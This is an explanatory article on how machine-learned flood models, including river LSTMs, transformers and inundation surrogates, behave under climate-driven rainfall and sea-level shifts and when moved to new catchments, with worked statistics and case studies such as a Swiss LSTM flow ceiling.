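# Learned flood models outside their training data: climate change and new locations

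## What learned flood models do and how their inputs can change

A learned flood model is a computer model, fitted to data, that predicts river flow, water level, flood depth or the occurrence of a flood from inputs such as rainfall, terrain and sea level. Hydrologists have long used physical simulators for this, which divide a river or floodplain into small cells and solve equations for how water moves between them. Those equations hold in any valley and any storm, whereas a learned model has only the patterns in its training data, which come from past storms, scenarios chosen for simulation, and particular places. Climate change is bringing heavier rain and higher seas, and people in many cities and river basins without their own model would like to use one built elsewhere. In both cases, the model may be used in conditions that its training data do not cover.

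### Inputs, outputs and training data

Rainfall-runoff models predict a river's flow at a given point from the weather over its catchment, the land that drains to that point. Their training data come from gauges, instruments that log a river's level or flow, often for decades. In *RiverFormer*, Ozer, Papp and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on data from 3,616 gauges around the world. For each forecast, it takes 365 days of past weather averaged over the catchment, a seven-day weather forecast and 84 fixed attributes of the catchment. It predicts the discharge (the volume of water passing per second) for the current day and each of the next seven. It receives no recent readings from the river, so it has to infer how wet the ground already is from the past year's weather. Most such models in operational use are long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), neural networks that carry a memory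 from one time step to the next. RiverFormer is a transformer, which processes the whole year in parallel.

Inundation models map where water stands and how deep it is. A gauge measures only a single point, so developers produce training maps by running a physical simulator many times. They then train a network, called a surrogate, to reproduce the simulator's output. In *Toward an Operational GNN-Based Multimesh Surrogate for Fast Flood Forecasting*, Mercier, Lapeyre and colleagues (2026) built a surrogate for the lower Têt, a river in southern France with about 100,000 people on its floodplain. At each point of a mesh, the network receives the current water depth and velocity, the ground elevation, the surface friction and the discharge entering upstream. It predicts depth and velocity half an hour later, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next half hour. The team used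 56 simulated floods, made by scaling each of four typical flood shapes from the historical record to 14 peak flows between 1,000 cubic metres per second (the 2020 flood) and 3,600 (the 1940 flood). They trained the network on 40 of these floods and tested it on the other 16. A surrogate learns any errors in its simulator, so it can match the simulator closely and still differ from a real flood.

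Flood classifiers predict only whether a flood will happen in a given area. Google's urban flash-flood model, announced in March 2026 in *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026), gives the probability of a flash flood within the next 24 hours in a square of 20 by 20 kilometres. According to Google's *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?*, its inputs are seven days of past weather, a one-day forecast and fixed attributes such as land cover and soil. Flash floods often happen far from any gauge, so for training data Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen (2026), in *Introducing Groundsource*, used the language model Gemini to extract 2.6 million flood records from news reports. News coverage is densest in cities, and Google restricts the forecasts to areas with more than about 100 people per square kilometre.

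### Why forecasters and planners use them

Learned models are used for flood maps mostly because they are fast. On the Têt, the surrogate makes a six-hour prediction in about 0.4 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU), while the simulator needs about 180 minutes on 56 processor cores. The surrogate is therefore roughly 27,000 times faster, although this overstates its advantage a little, because the hardware differs and the surrogate works on 16,222 mesh points where the simulator has 412,844. Much of the computing is also done beforehand, since the simulator took up to ten hours to produce each 40-hour training flood, but this doesn't add to the wait for a prediction during an emergency.

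Planners care more about the number of runs. Hassan, Karapetyan and colleagues (2026) report in *Climate adaptation-aware flood prediction for coastal cities using Deep Learning* that simulating one map of peak flooding on the Abu Dhabi coast takes 71 to 73 hours, while their surrogate takes 0.22 seconds. They divide the coast into 17 segments, each with or without a seawall, which gives 131,072 possible layouts. Simulating them all in sequence would take more than a thousand years.

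Ozer and colleagues note that physical river models are hard to calibrate and that their skill varies considerably between basins. According to Zlydenko and Cohen, physically modelling flash floods in cities worldwide would take too many resources because intense rain, sealed surfaces and drains interact. A learned model avoids both problems if there are enough records of past floods.

### How researchers score the predictions

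Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) compares a model's squared errors with those of a constant guess at the observed mean:

NSE = 1 − Σ(predicted − observed)² / Σ(observed − mean observed)²

A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than the mean scores 0, and a model worse than the mean scores below 0. Across 1,033 gauges, Ozer and colleagues found a median NSE of 0.59 for RiverFormer and 0.54 for an LSTM that they trained on the same data. GloFAS, a physics-based global system, scored 0.16. (The GloFAS figures come from a reconstruction of past flows and not from forecasts, so they serve as a reference line only.)

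Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE) splits the comparison into the correlation r between predicted and observed flow, the ratio α of their standard deviations and the ratio β of their means:

KGE = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (β − 1)²]

A perfect model again scores 1, but zero has no special meaning here: a constant guess at the mean scores about −0.41.

Root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, in the units of the prediction. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so models can rank differently on RMSE than on average absolute error. Hassan and colleagues' neural network for mapping coastal floods had about half the average absolute error of a simple regression method but more than twice the RMSE, because it made a few much larger errors.

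The usual scores for flood extent and for warnings are based on hits, false alarms and misses. Precision is the share of predicted floods that happened, and recall is the share of actual floods that the model predicted. The critical success index (CSI) is hits divided by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses. It excludes land that the model correctly predicted would stay dry, which matters when most of the map is dry. CSI also depends on how deep water must be before a cell counts as flooded. Mercier and colleagues used both 5 and 30 centimetres, and their best configuration at one depth was not the best at the other.

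Zlydenko and Cohen estimate that the US National Weather Service's flash-flood warnings have a precision of 44% and a recall of 22%, after converting them to the same squares and 24-hour windows as their own model. The true precision is probably higher for both the Weather Service and Google's model, because a correct warning counts as a false alarm if no newspaper reported the flood.

The return period of a flood is the average time between events at least as large, so a 100-year flood has about a 1% chance of occurring in any year and about a 26% chance of occurring at least once in 30 years. Because few records are long enough to contain many such events, Ozer and colleagues fitted a statistical curve to each gauge's yearly maximum flows to estimate the flows for return periods from 1.5 to 20 years. RiverFormer detected floods best at the 1.5- and 2-year levels, and GloFAS did best at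 the 20-year level. These results are based on 6,718 flood days at the lowest level but only 92 at the highest, so they are weak evidence of how the models rank on large floods. A high NSE over a whole year is even weaker evidence of skill on large floods, since most days in a year have no flood.

### Input shift and response shift

Let x be everything the model receives and y the flood that follows. Then p(x) describes how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) describes how often each flood follows a given input. In *input shift*, which statisticians call covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) doesn't. For example, cloudbursts become more common over a city whose drainage hasn't changed. In *response shift*, or concept shift, p(y|x) changes. For example, builders pave over the fields upstream, which the model's inputs don't record, and the same cloudburst then leaves deeper water.

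Input shift can be fairly harmless or very serious, depending on whether the new inputs lie inside the training range, the region of input space that the training data cover.

In some cases, inputs already in the training data may simply become more common. For example, a hypothetical model might err by 5 centimetres in ordinary storms and by 40 in severe ones. If severe storms rise from 1% to 5% of all storms, its average error grows from 5.35 to 6.75 centimetres, although the model has not changed. The developers can calculate this growth in advance because they have severe storms in their data. They can also reduce it by collecting more such storms or giving them more weight in training.

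Neither step is available once inputs leave the training range. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) explains why. The training range corresponds formally to the support of p(x), which is the set of points whose every neighbourhood, however small, has positive probability. The training distribution does not determine p(y|x) outside the support, so any response there is compatible with the data. The Têt surrogate will return a map for a flood of 5,000 cubic metres per second, but that map depends on how the network happens to extend its curves past 3,600. The 16 test floods cannot show whether the map is right, because they come from the same set of shapes and peaks as the 40 training floods.

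The same gap makes response shift hard to measure, because nobody can compare the old and new responses at an input for which the old data contain no response. Chen and Xia instead pair new inputs with training inputs, mostly close neighbours, and compare the floods (in their general terms, the labels) across each pair. From this they derive an upper limit on the error in the new setting. The limit grows with the distance between the two sets of inputs and with how steeply the model's output can change. It is useful when the new inputs are slightly outside the training range, but much less useful when they are far outside it. Estimating it requires some observed outcomes from the new setting.

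Inputs can also fall outside the training data when each is within its own training range but the combination is new. For example, the training data may include deep snow and warm rain but no warm rain falling on deep snow.

Whether a change in the world counts as input shift or response shift depends on the model's inputs. For example, two versions of the same coastal surrogate handle sea level differently. *Deep Vision-Based Framework for Coastal Flood Prediction Under Climate Change Impacts* (Karapetyan, Chow and Madanat, 2024) describes the first version, CASPIAN, built for Abu Dhabi. Its only input is which of the 17 shoreline segments have a seawall, and all 174 training simulations assume a sea 0.5 metres higher than today's. If the sea rises by a full metre, the input stays the same but the flood is deeper, so this is a response shift. CASPIAN will still produce its half-metre map,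 and no check on its inputs could detect the error.

Its successor, CASPIAN-v2, the surrogate of Hassan and colleagues, takes sea-level rise as an additional input. For this model the same extra half metre is an input shift, and a user can check whether the value lies within the range of the training runs. This helps, but only to a limited extent, because the main training data included Abu Dhabi only at 0.5 metres of sea-level rise and San Francisco Bay only at 1.0 metre. That gave the network little basis for separating the effect of sea level from the effect of location.

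Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) discuss the general case in *When Shift Happens*. If a variable missing from the model's inputs affects the outcome, a change in that variable appears in the data as a change in p(y|x). In one synthetic test, a regression without the hidden variable learned a trend of the wrong sign, and adding a measurement related to that variable improved its predictions in new settings. They also point out that hidden variables usually affect both the inputs and the outcome, so that p(x) and p(y|x) change together.

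Sometimes no such measurement exists. Google's flash-flood model cannot predict floods from a failed dam or levee, because its inputs describe weather and land, which look the same whether or not the structure holds. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods for estimating how common each class is in a dataset, describes response shift as the hardest kind of shift for any learned model. No model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the link between inputs and outcomes, so the paper suggests further training, possibly on new labelled examples. For floods, getting those examples means waiting for new floods or running new simulations.

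### Moving a model to a new setting

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on data from the setting where it will be used. In *AIFL*, Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026) trained a global river model on a long reconstruction of past weather, then fine-tuned it on archived weather forecasts, the input it receives in daily use. Ozer and colleagues faced the same mismatch between training and daily-use inputs, and instead drew more of their training samples from the years with archived forecasts. Accuracy fell as the share of those samples rose. They suspect that this shorter period had too little variety in river conditions.

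In few-shot transfer, a model is retrained on a handful of examples from the new setting before it is used there. Hassan and colleagues adapted CASPIAN-v2 this way, with 24 simulated scenarios for each new sea level. Zero-shot transfer uses no new examples. Lammers, Arévalo and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep U-Net Framework for Flood Hazard Mapping Using Hydraulic Simulations*, tested it on the Wupper, a river in western Germany. Their surrogate predicts the maximum water level from ground elevation and discharge. At Beyenburg, where they trained it, it reached an NSE of 0.9994 and an RMSE of about 2 centimetres. At two other sites in the same catchment, the NSE fell to −1.52 and −1.15, with an RMSE of more than a metre, so predicting the mean water level everywhere would have been more accurate. The discharges in those tests were within the range used at Beyenburg, but the terrain was not.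 At Kohlfurth, where the NSE was −1.15, the highest ground is about 7 metres lower than the lowest ground in the training area.

A model is well calibrated if its uncertainty estimates match what happens: its 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time, or, for a classifier, floods follow about 30% of the predictions that give a 30% chance. RiverFormer predicts a full probability distribution for each day's flow, which anyone with gauge records can check in this way. Many other models predict a single number, and their users often train several copies from different random starting points and use the spread of the predictions, called the ensemble spread, as an error bar. Because the copies share the same training data, they can also share the same errors.

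## How climate change moves rainfall and sea level beyond past records

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37°C relative to 1850–1900 by 2025, and was warming it by about 0.27°C per decade. At that rate, warming would reach 2°C in the late 2040s. Learned flood models are trained on gauge records that go back decades, so on average the records describe a cooler climate than the one in which forecasters and planners will use the models.

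Air near the ground can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, according to the Clausius-Clapeyron relation, which links temperature to the vapour pressure at which air becomes saturated. Because a storm can only drop the moisture available to it, the heaviest rain should strengthen at roughly the same rate. Using nearly 50,000 long rain-gauge records, *Scaling of Rainfall Intensity and Frequency with Rising Temperatures* (2026) found that the most probable change in rainfall intensity follows this rate. Evaporation doesn't increase as fast, so the air takes longer to regain its moisture and it rains less often.

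### Heavier days and heavier hours

In the *Summary for Policymakers* of its 2021 Sixth Assessment Report, the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projects that extreme daily rain will intensify by about 7% per degree Celsius of global warming. At 2°C of warming, the daily rainfall expected on land once in ten years is projected to be 14% heavier than in 1850–1900, and the 1850–1900 amount is projected to fall 1.7 times as often (with a range of 1.6 to 2.0 across climate models). At 4°C, the once-in-ten-years rainfall is projected to be 30% heavier, and the 1850–1900 amount to fall 2.7 times as often.

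Observations of daily rain agree with the projections at the global scale. According to the IPCC's chapter on extremes, the wettest day of the year has become wetter over land since the mid-twentieth century, at a rate consistent with Clausius-Clapeyron. In central India, days with more than 100 mm of rain have become more common and days with 5 to 100 mm less common. Individual regions can differ greatly from the global figure because winds and storm tracks change too. For example, heavy rain has mostly decreased in southern and eastern Australia, and projections for the southern Mediterranean show a decrease or no change. A developer therefore can't just add 7% per degree of warming to one city's storm rainfall.

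Flash floods depend more on the heaviest hour of rain than on the daily total, but the evidence for changes in hourly rain is weaker. The IPCC has very low confidence in a global increase so far, although regional studies on almost every continent point to heavier hourly rain. Hourly records are short, patchy and, according to Kalashnikov (2026), difficult to obtain and check for errors. A recent storm dropped about 81 mm on Oxnard, California, in one hour. Across the western United States, the wettest hour of the year has intensified by 10.3% since 2000. That is more than expected from the warming over those years at 7% per degree, but natural swings in the weather can account for much of a change over 25 years.

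Studies can work with short records by comparing warm or humid days with cooler or drier ones at the same gauge. *Consistent large-scale response of hourly extreme precipitation* did this for more than 7,000 hourly gauges, using the dew point, a measure of how much moisture the air contains. Extreme hourly rain increased at one to two times the Clausius-Clapeyron rate, or roughly 7 to 14% per degree, at more than 60% of the gauges. The rates were consistently higher than those for daily rain. *Sub-seasonal Modulation and Predictability of Indian monsoon hourly Rainfall Extremes* (2026) found smaller increases in India, of 4 to 5% per degree of air temperature over much of the temperature range.

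The IPCC advises against reading such rates as forecasts. Warm days and cool days bring different kinds of storm, so the comparison mixes the effect of temperature with the effect of storm type. Over Australia and North America, the geographical pattern of these rates also differs from the changes that regional climate models project. Better evidence comes from weather models with a grid fine enough to simulate individual thunderclouds, although they need so much computing power that simulations are short and exist for only a few regions. Carbon Brief's *How hourly rainfall extremes are changing in a warming climate* reports that these models consistently give increases of 10 to 14% per degree for the most extreme downpours. For a flash-flood model, 7% per degree is therefore better treated as a low or middle estimate of the shift than as an upper limit.

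Much of the world lacks exact records of past rainfall. Forster and colleagues cite an estimate that only 13.4% of the land surface meets the World Meteorological Organization's requirements for monitoring annual rainfall.

### More frequent rain and record rain

Warming makes a given depth of rain more frequent, and it also makes the rarest falls deeper. For a learned model these are different problems, as an example with invented but realistic numbers shows. Suppose that the wettest day of each year at some station follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard curve for yearly maxima, with a location of 50 mm and a scale of 11 mm:

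P(yearly maximum ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−(x − 50) / 11))

The location is the depth at which the curve peaks, and the scale sets how slowly greater depths become rarer. The 100-year rain is the depth that a year stays below with probability 0.99:

x = 50 − 11 × ln(−ln 0.99) = 50 + 11 × 4.60 ≈ 101 mm

If rainfall depths increase by 7% per degree, two degrees of warming multiplies every depth by 1.07², or about 1.145. The location parameter becomes 57.2 mm and the scale parameter 12.6 mm. The chance of a day above 101 mm in any given year is now about 3.1%, so the old 100-year rain returns about every 32 years. The new 100-year rain is about 115 mm.

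| Daily rain | Return period before | Return period after | Increase in frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 mm | 2 years | 1.4 years | 1.4 times |
| 75 mm | 10 years | 4.5 years | 2.2 times |
| 101 mm | 100 years | 32 years | 3.1 times |
| 126 mm | 1,000 years | 235 years | 4.3 times |

Warming increases the frequency of the rarest rain the most. If the scaling factor is k, the frequency of a rare depth x rises by a factor of about exp(x(1 − 1/k) / 11), which increases with x. Climate models show the same tendency. In one set of simulations that the IPCC reports, 2°C of warming makes today's 20-year rain 22% more frequent and today's 100-year rain more than 45% more frequent. These increases are smaller than those in the table, partly because today's climate has already warmed and partly because the factor depends on how quickly frequency falls with depth at each location.

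When the return period of a 101 mm day drops from 100 years to 32, the model receives a familiar input more often, provided that its training data contain such days. The 100-year rain also rises to 115 mm, an amount that most records lack. In the old climate, 115 mm was a 375-year rain, so a 40-year record had only about a 10% chance of including one. Pooling many gauges, as Ozer and colleagues did for RiverFormer, makes it much more likely that some catchment in the training data has had such a day. The model then has to apply what it learned from that catchment to one with different slopes and soils.

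### Reweighting past storms

If the future contains the same inputs in different proportions, developers can correct for the change without any data from the future. They need the density ratio, which compares how common an input x is in the new conditions and in the old:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

In the Gumbel example, the ratio is about 0.7 for a yearly maximum of 50 mm, 1.8 for 75 mm and 2.7 for 101 mm. Now let L(x) be the model's average error at input x. Its average error in the new climate is

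∫ L(x) p_new(x) dx = ∫ L(x) w(x) p_old(x) dx

The right-hand side is an average over the old distribution, so developers can estimate it from old data by multiplying the error on each example by w, a method called importance weighting. The earlier hypothetical model had errors of 5 centimetres in ordinary storms and 40 in severe ones. If severe storms go from 1% to 5% of all storms, their weight is 5 and the weight of ordinary storms is 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The weighted error on the old data is 0.99 × 0.96 × 5 + 0.01 × 5 × 40 ≈ 6.75 centimetres, which is exactly the model's average error in the new climate. Using the same weights during training makes the network fit severe storms more closely, usually with larger errors in ordinary ones.

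The method corrects input shift but not response shift. It also takes p_new from a climate projection, so any error in the projection affects the correction. Another weakness is that large weights can fall on a few examples. If a record contains only two severe storms, the network learns about all severe storms from those two, however heavily the developers weight them.

Where p_old is zero, the ratio is undefined and there is no training example to weight. None of the Têt surrogate's 40 training floods exceeds 3,600 cubic metres per second, so no weighting of them can represent a larger flood. The equation above also fails, because its right-hand side omits every future storm outside the old range. If a tenth of future storms fall outside that range, the weighted error covers only the other nine tenths, and it will be too low if the model does worse on the omitted storms.

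A Gumbel curve never reaches zero, so 115 mm of rain has a well-defined weight of 3.3. But developers have only a finite sample from that curve, and if the sample stops at 105 mm, it contains no 115 mm example to weight. They have to extend the training data instead, for example by simulating larger storms.

### Higher seas

Relative to its normal variation, sea level has moved further from past conditions than rainfall has, and it will keep rising for centuries. Forster and colleagues put the global rise since 1901 at about 230 millimetres. They put the average rate at 1.69 millimetres a year in 1976–1995 and 3.67 in 2006–2025. The World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026) gives 2.65 millimetres a year for 1993–2011 and 4.75 for 2012–2025. Both sets of figures show the rise accelerating, though they cover different periods and Forster and colleagues' rates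 depend heavily on the first and last years. Sea level rose only 0.4 millimetres in 2025, as El Niño gave way to La Niña.

Projections for the middle of the century are fairly close together. Relative to 1995–2014, the IPCC gives a likely rise by 2050 of 0.15 to 0.23 metres under very low emissions and 0.20 to 0.29 metres under very high emissions. By 2100 they have spread out, as the IPCC's ranges show:

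| Emissions | Likely rise by 2100 | Likely rise by 2150 |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.28–0.55 m | 0.37–0.86 m |
| Low | 0.32–0.62 m | 0.46–0.99 m |
| Intermediate | 0.44–0.76 m | 0.66–1.33 m |
| Very high | 0.63–1.01 m | 0.98–1.88 m |

Because scientists poorly understand how ice sheets collapse, the IPCC can't rule out a sea level rise of nearly 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 under very high emissions. The rise should be within 20% of the global average along about two thirds of the world's coastline. Elsewhere the difference can be larger, and in a few regions the land is rising fast enough to cancel the rise in sea level.

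A surrogate for planning up to 2050 could cover the likely range with a handful of sea levels between today's and 0.3 metres higher. A surrogate for 2100 needs simulations with sea levels up to at least 1 metre higher, and up to 2 metres if planners want to include the unlikely cases. CASPIAN's training data cover neither range because they use a single sea level of 0.5 metres.

A few decimetres may sound modest next to a storm surge of several metres, but they change the frequency of coastal flooding enormously. Suppose that the sea at some harbour exceeds a height z on average N(z) times a year, with

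N(z) = exp((m − z) / s)

Here m is the height that the sea exceeds once a year on average, and s, in metres, sets how slowly higher levels become rarer. Now let the average sea level rise by d while storms and tides stay the same. A storm that would have reached z − d now reaches z, so the new count is

N(z − d) = exp((m − z + d) / s) = exp(d / s) × N(z)

The sea therefore exceeds each height exp(d/s) times as often. For a rise d of 0.5 metres, the factor is e⁵ ≈ 148 on a coast where s is 0.1 metres, and e²·⁵ ≈ 12 where s is 0.2 metres. After this rise, the sea exceeds the old 100-year level about three times every two years on the first coast and about once every eight years on the second.

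On calm coasts s is small, because storms push the sea only slightly above its usual high tides and the extreme levels lie close together. The old 100-year level is s × ln 100, or 4.6s, above the once-a-year level, which is 46 centimetres on the calm coast and 92 on the stormier one. Half a metre of sea-level rise therefore lifts the once-a-year level past the old 100-year level on the calm coast, but only about halfway to it on the stormier one. The calm coast also exceeds its past record sooner. With 50 years of data and no sea-level rise, the next year has about a 2% chance of setting a new record on either coast. After a rise of half a metre, that chance is about 20% on the stormier coast and 75% on the calm one.

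The IPCC expects that by 2100, water levels that used to occur once a century will occur at least once a year at more than half of all tide gauges. According to the formula, this happens wherever local sea level rises by more than 4.6s.

The factor is very sensitive to the projected sea-level rise. Under intermediate emissions, the likely range of 0.44 to 0.76 metres gives factors from about 80 to about 2,000 on the calm coast. The upper number isn't reliable, because the exponential formula describes rare high levels and fits badly once the sea passes the threshold many times a year. The formula also assumes that storms don't change. Still, because the factor is so sensitive, a planner with a decent estimate of sea-level rise can have a very poor estimate of how often a particular street will flood.

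Warming multiplies rainfall depths, so the frequency of the rarest rainfalls increases by the largest factor. Sea-level rise instead adds the same amount to every water level and multiplies all the frequencies equally. Importance weighting helps little on a calm coast, because much of the new distribution of water levels soon lies above the highest level on record.

### Rain, river and surge together

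A compound event combines several hazards, such as heavy rain, a swollen river and a storm surge (the rise in the sea when wind and low pressure push water towards land). These hazards can be worse together than separately because rivers and storm drains can't empty into a high sea, so rain that would normally run off collects in the streets. The IPCC has medium confidence that compound flooding has already become more likely in some places, and high confidence that it will become more likely as seas rise and heavy rain intensifies.

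Days with both heavy rain and a very high sea are rare in training data because the probabilities multiply. If each occurs on 1% of days and the two are independent, they coincide on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, and a 20-year record has only about an even chance of containing such a day. If heavy rain becomes twice as common and very high seas ten times as common, they coincide about every 16 months. Real storms often bring rain and surge together, so the starting frequency is usually higher than calculated here, but the increase can still be large.

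The density ratio w may be moderate for rain alone and for sea level alone even when p_old is zero for the combination of the two, or when the training sample has no examples of it. Checking each input separately would miss this problem. CASPIAN and CASPIAN-v2 do not take rain as an input, so this problem does not arise for them. A cloudburst during a high tide is instead a response shift for both, because their inputs are the same as on a dry day.

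Wildfire can also combine with rain to worsen flooding, because burned ground sheds far more water than the same ground with its vegetation. Kalashnikov describes a storm in which flows down steep, recently burned slopes killed 23 people. Wildfire is increasing in the region. A model whose land-cover input predates the fire cannot distinguish burned ground from vegetated ground.

### Whether river floods have followed the rain

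Gauge records don't show the general rise in river floods that one might expect if heavy rain has increased. The largest comparison that the IPCC cites covers more than 3,500 gauges in the United States, central and northern Europe, Africa, Brazil and Australia between 1961 and 2005. The largest flow of the year increased significantly at 7.1% of them and decreased significantly at 11.9%. Floods have grown in north-western Europe, the north-eastern United States and the Amazon, among other places, and have shrunk in parts of the Mediterranean, Australia, Africa and the south-western United States. The IPCC has low confidence in any global trend.

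One side of the dispute holds that rain is only one cause of river floods and often not the main one. Dry soil absorbs much of a storm's rain, so longer dry spells between storms can offset heavier rain. In cold regions the largest floods come from melting snow, and warming leaves less time for snow to build up. Dams and flood defences also hold back peak flows that would otherwise appear in the records.

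Others point out that these effects matter less as storms get larger. Once the soil is saturated and the reservoirs are full, extra rain runs straight into the river, so the most extreme floods should increase with the most extreme rain even if ordinary yearly floods don't. Some studies from the United States, China and the western Mediterranean support this. The trends at the 3,500 gauges can't show whether it is true, because they are based on each year's largest flow, which is usually a fairly ordinary flood. Gauges are also sparse in much of Africa, South America and Asia.

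There is much less disagreement about small catchments and cities. Water reaches the drains within minutes or hours, and the IPCC treats heavier rain as a reasonable indicator of more flash flooding if the ground surface stays the same.

Physical simulators don't resolve the dispute over large rivers. The IPCC notes that regional river models reproduce moderately high flows reasonably well but can have large errors for flows with less than a 2% chance of occurring in a year. A surrogate trained on one of these models inherits its errors, which are largest for the floods that warming is likely to make more common.

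A rainfall-runoff model that takes a full year of weather data as input can in principle account for drier soil and thinner snow, as long as its training data include enough cases of heavy rain on dry soil. But it can't account for a new dam or a change in how operators run an existing one unless its inputs describe the dam.

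## Why recurrent river models stop responding to heavier rain

Most learned models that predict river flow are LSTMs, and an LSTM of the usual design has a maximum flow it can predict, however much rain it receives. Developers can calculate this maximum from the trained network's weights. In a Swiss experiment, it was lower than dozens of flows in the network's training data, so such a model can underestimate large floods even before climate change brings heavier rain than the training data contains.

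### One day in an LSTM

An LSTM processes the weather one day at a time. From each day to the next it carries two lists of numbers: the cell state c, which is its memory, and the hidden state h, from which it computes the flow. A network with 64 units has 64 numbers in each list. Each day it combines the new inputs x (rain, temperature and so on, plus the fixed attributes of the catchment) with the previous day's hidden state h′ in four ways:

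| Quantity | Formula | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Input gate | i = σ(W_i x + U_i h′ + b_i) | 0 to 1 |
| Forget gate | f = σ(W_f x + U_f h′ + b_f) | 0 to 1 |
| Output gate | o = σ(W_o x + U_o h′ + b_o) | 0 to 1 |
| New content | g = tanh(W_g x + U_g h′ + b_g) | −1 to 1 |

Training sets the weights W and U and the offsets b, which then stay the same for every catchment and every storm. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. Both curves are S-shaped and almost flat at the ends. The network then updates each unit's memory and hidden state, where c′ is the previous day's memory:

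c = f × c′ + i × g

h = o × tanh(c)

The forget gate sets how much of the old memory stays, the input gate sets how much new content enters, and the output gate sets how much of the memory shows in the hidden state. For example, suppose a unit's memory is 0.8 after a wet week, and a rainy day gives f = 0.9, i = 0.5, g = 0.6 and o = 0.7. The new memory is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.02, and the hidden state is 0.7 × tanh(1.02) ≈ 0.54.

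Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, note that this structure resembles how hydrologists think of a catchment, as a set of stores whose contents change from day to day. But unlike real stores, an LSTM's don't have to follow physical rules, and its equations don't require rain that enters the model to stay in memory or leave as flow.

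After the last day, a final layer turns the n hidden values into a single prediction by taking a weighted sum:

y = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

### The ceiling on predicted flow

Kratzert and colleagues derived the maximum from the last two formulas. The output gate is less than 1 and tanh(c) lies between −1 and 1, so every h also lies between −1 and 1. A term w × h therefore can't be larger than the absolute value of w, which gives

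y < b + |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|

Rain does not appear on the right-hand side. Once training ends, the weights are fixed and so is the ceiling.

Take a toy network with three units, weights of 1.2, −0.5 and 0.8, and an offset b of 0.1. Its output cannot exceed 0.1 + 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.6. To get near that value, the first and third hidden values must approach 1 while the second approaches −1. Developers usually normalise flows before training by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so the 2.6 has to go back through the same conversion. If the mean is 3 mm/day and the standard deviation is 5 mm/day, the ceiling is 3 + 5 × 2.6 = 16 mm/day. (Flow in mm/day is the volume of water per day divided by the catchment's area, which makes it directly comparable with rainfall. From a catchment of 100 square kilometres, 1 mm/day is about 1.2 cubic metres per second.)

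The response flattens well before the ceiling. With the output gate fully open, a memory of 1 gives a hidden value of 0.76, a memory of 2 gives 0.96 and a memory of 3 gives 0.995. Tripling the memory from 1 to 3 therefore raises the unit's contribution to the flow by less than a third.

The height of the ceiling depends on the flows in the training data, because training increases the weights in the model's final layer only as far as needed to match those flows. Kratzert and colleagues trained one set of LSTMs on single catchments and another on all 531 catchments of a standard US dataset together. Of roughly 1.9 million daily flows in the ten test years, more than 6,000 were above the ceiling of the model trained on that catchment alone, and only 10 were above the ceiling of the joint model. A very wet catchment in the training data raises the ceiling for all the others, which is a major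 reason to train on many rivers at once. However, of 150 papers from 2021 to 2023 that the team surveyed, 122 trained their models on individual catchments.

The ceiling formula applies to LSTMs with a linear final layer. Transformers such as RiverFormer and LSTMs with other kinds of output need separate analysis.

### Swiss storms heavier than the record

The network may fail to produce even flows that are below the ceiling. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, tested this with artificial storms. They trained five copies of a 64-unit LSTM on ten years of daily data from 196 Swiss catchments. For comparison, they trained a hybrid model, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a simple conventional model that tracks water through snow, soil and groundwater. The plain LSTM was slightly better by the usual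 measure, with a median NSE of 0.84 in later years against 0.79 for the hybrid.

The team then picked 201 days of very heavy rain in 25 of the catchments and replaced the recorded amounts, which ranged from 34 to 139 mm, with design storms. These are the rainfall depths that engineers use to plan infrastructure, and Switzerland's weather service estimates them from station records. The experiment used return periods of 50, 100 and 300 years and durations of one, three and five days, and left all other inputs unchanged. With the original rain, the LSTM was again the more accurate model on these days, with an RMSE of 1.08 mm/day against 1.22.

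The LSTM's ceiling was 73 mm/day, averaged over the five copies. The training data contain 66 days with higher flows, and the network was trained on each of them 20 times. The largest flow was 183 mm/day, in August 2005 on the Chli Schliere, a stream in central Switzerland. The network's highest output in the whole experiment was 60 mm/day, for a one-day storm of 304 mm at Magliaso-Ponte in the south of the country. The team then tried up to 1,000 mm a day for three and five days running. Five days at 1,000 mm bring more rain than any place in Switzerland has recorded in a year, but the output still didn't exceed 60 mm/day.

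Baste and colleagues also compared how much each model's flow grew between the 50-year and the 300-year one-day storm:

| Events | Rain | LSTM flow | Hybrid flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest event in each of the 25 catchments | +43% | +25% | +48% |
| Strongest event in the three most responsive catchments | +39% | +6% | +51% |

The LSTM's flow per millimetre of rain fell by about 13% across the 25 catchments and by about 24% in the three most responsive ones. Its predictions fell further below the hybrid's as they approached 60 mm/day. In catchments that shed little water, the LSTM stayed far from its limit and often predicted more flow than the hybrid. The gap was also smaller for three-day storms and smaller still for five-day storms, whose daily rain is less intense.

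Warming is likely to increase the rain in daily storms by much less than 43% this century. At 7% per degree, two degrees of warming would add about 14.5%. If the LSTM's flow scales with the same power of rainfall over this smaller increase, it would rise by about 9% in the average case and by only about 2% in the three most responsive catchments. By this rough estimate, a planner who ran such a model on future rainfall could conclude that floods on the most flood-prone rivers will hardly change.

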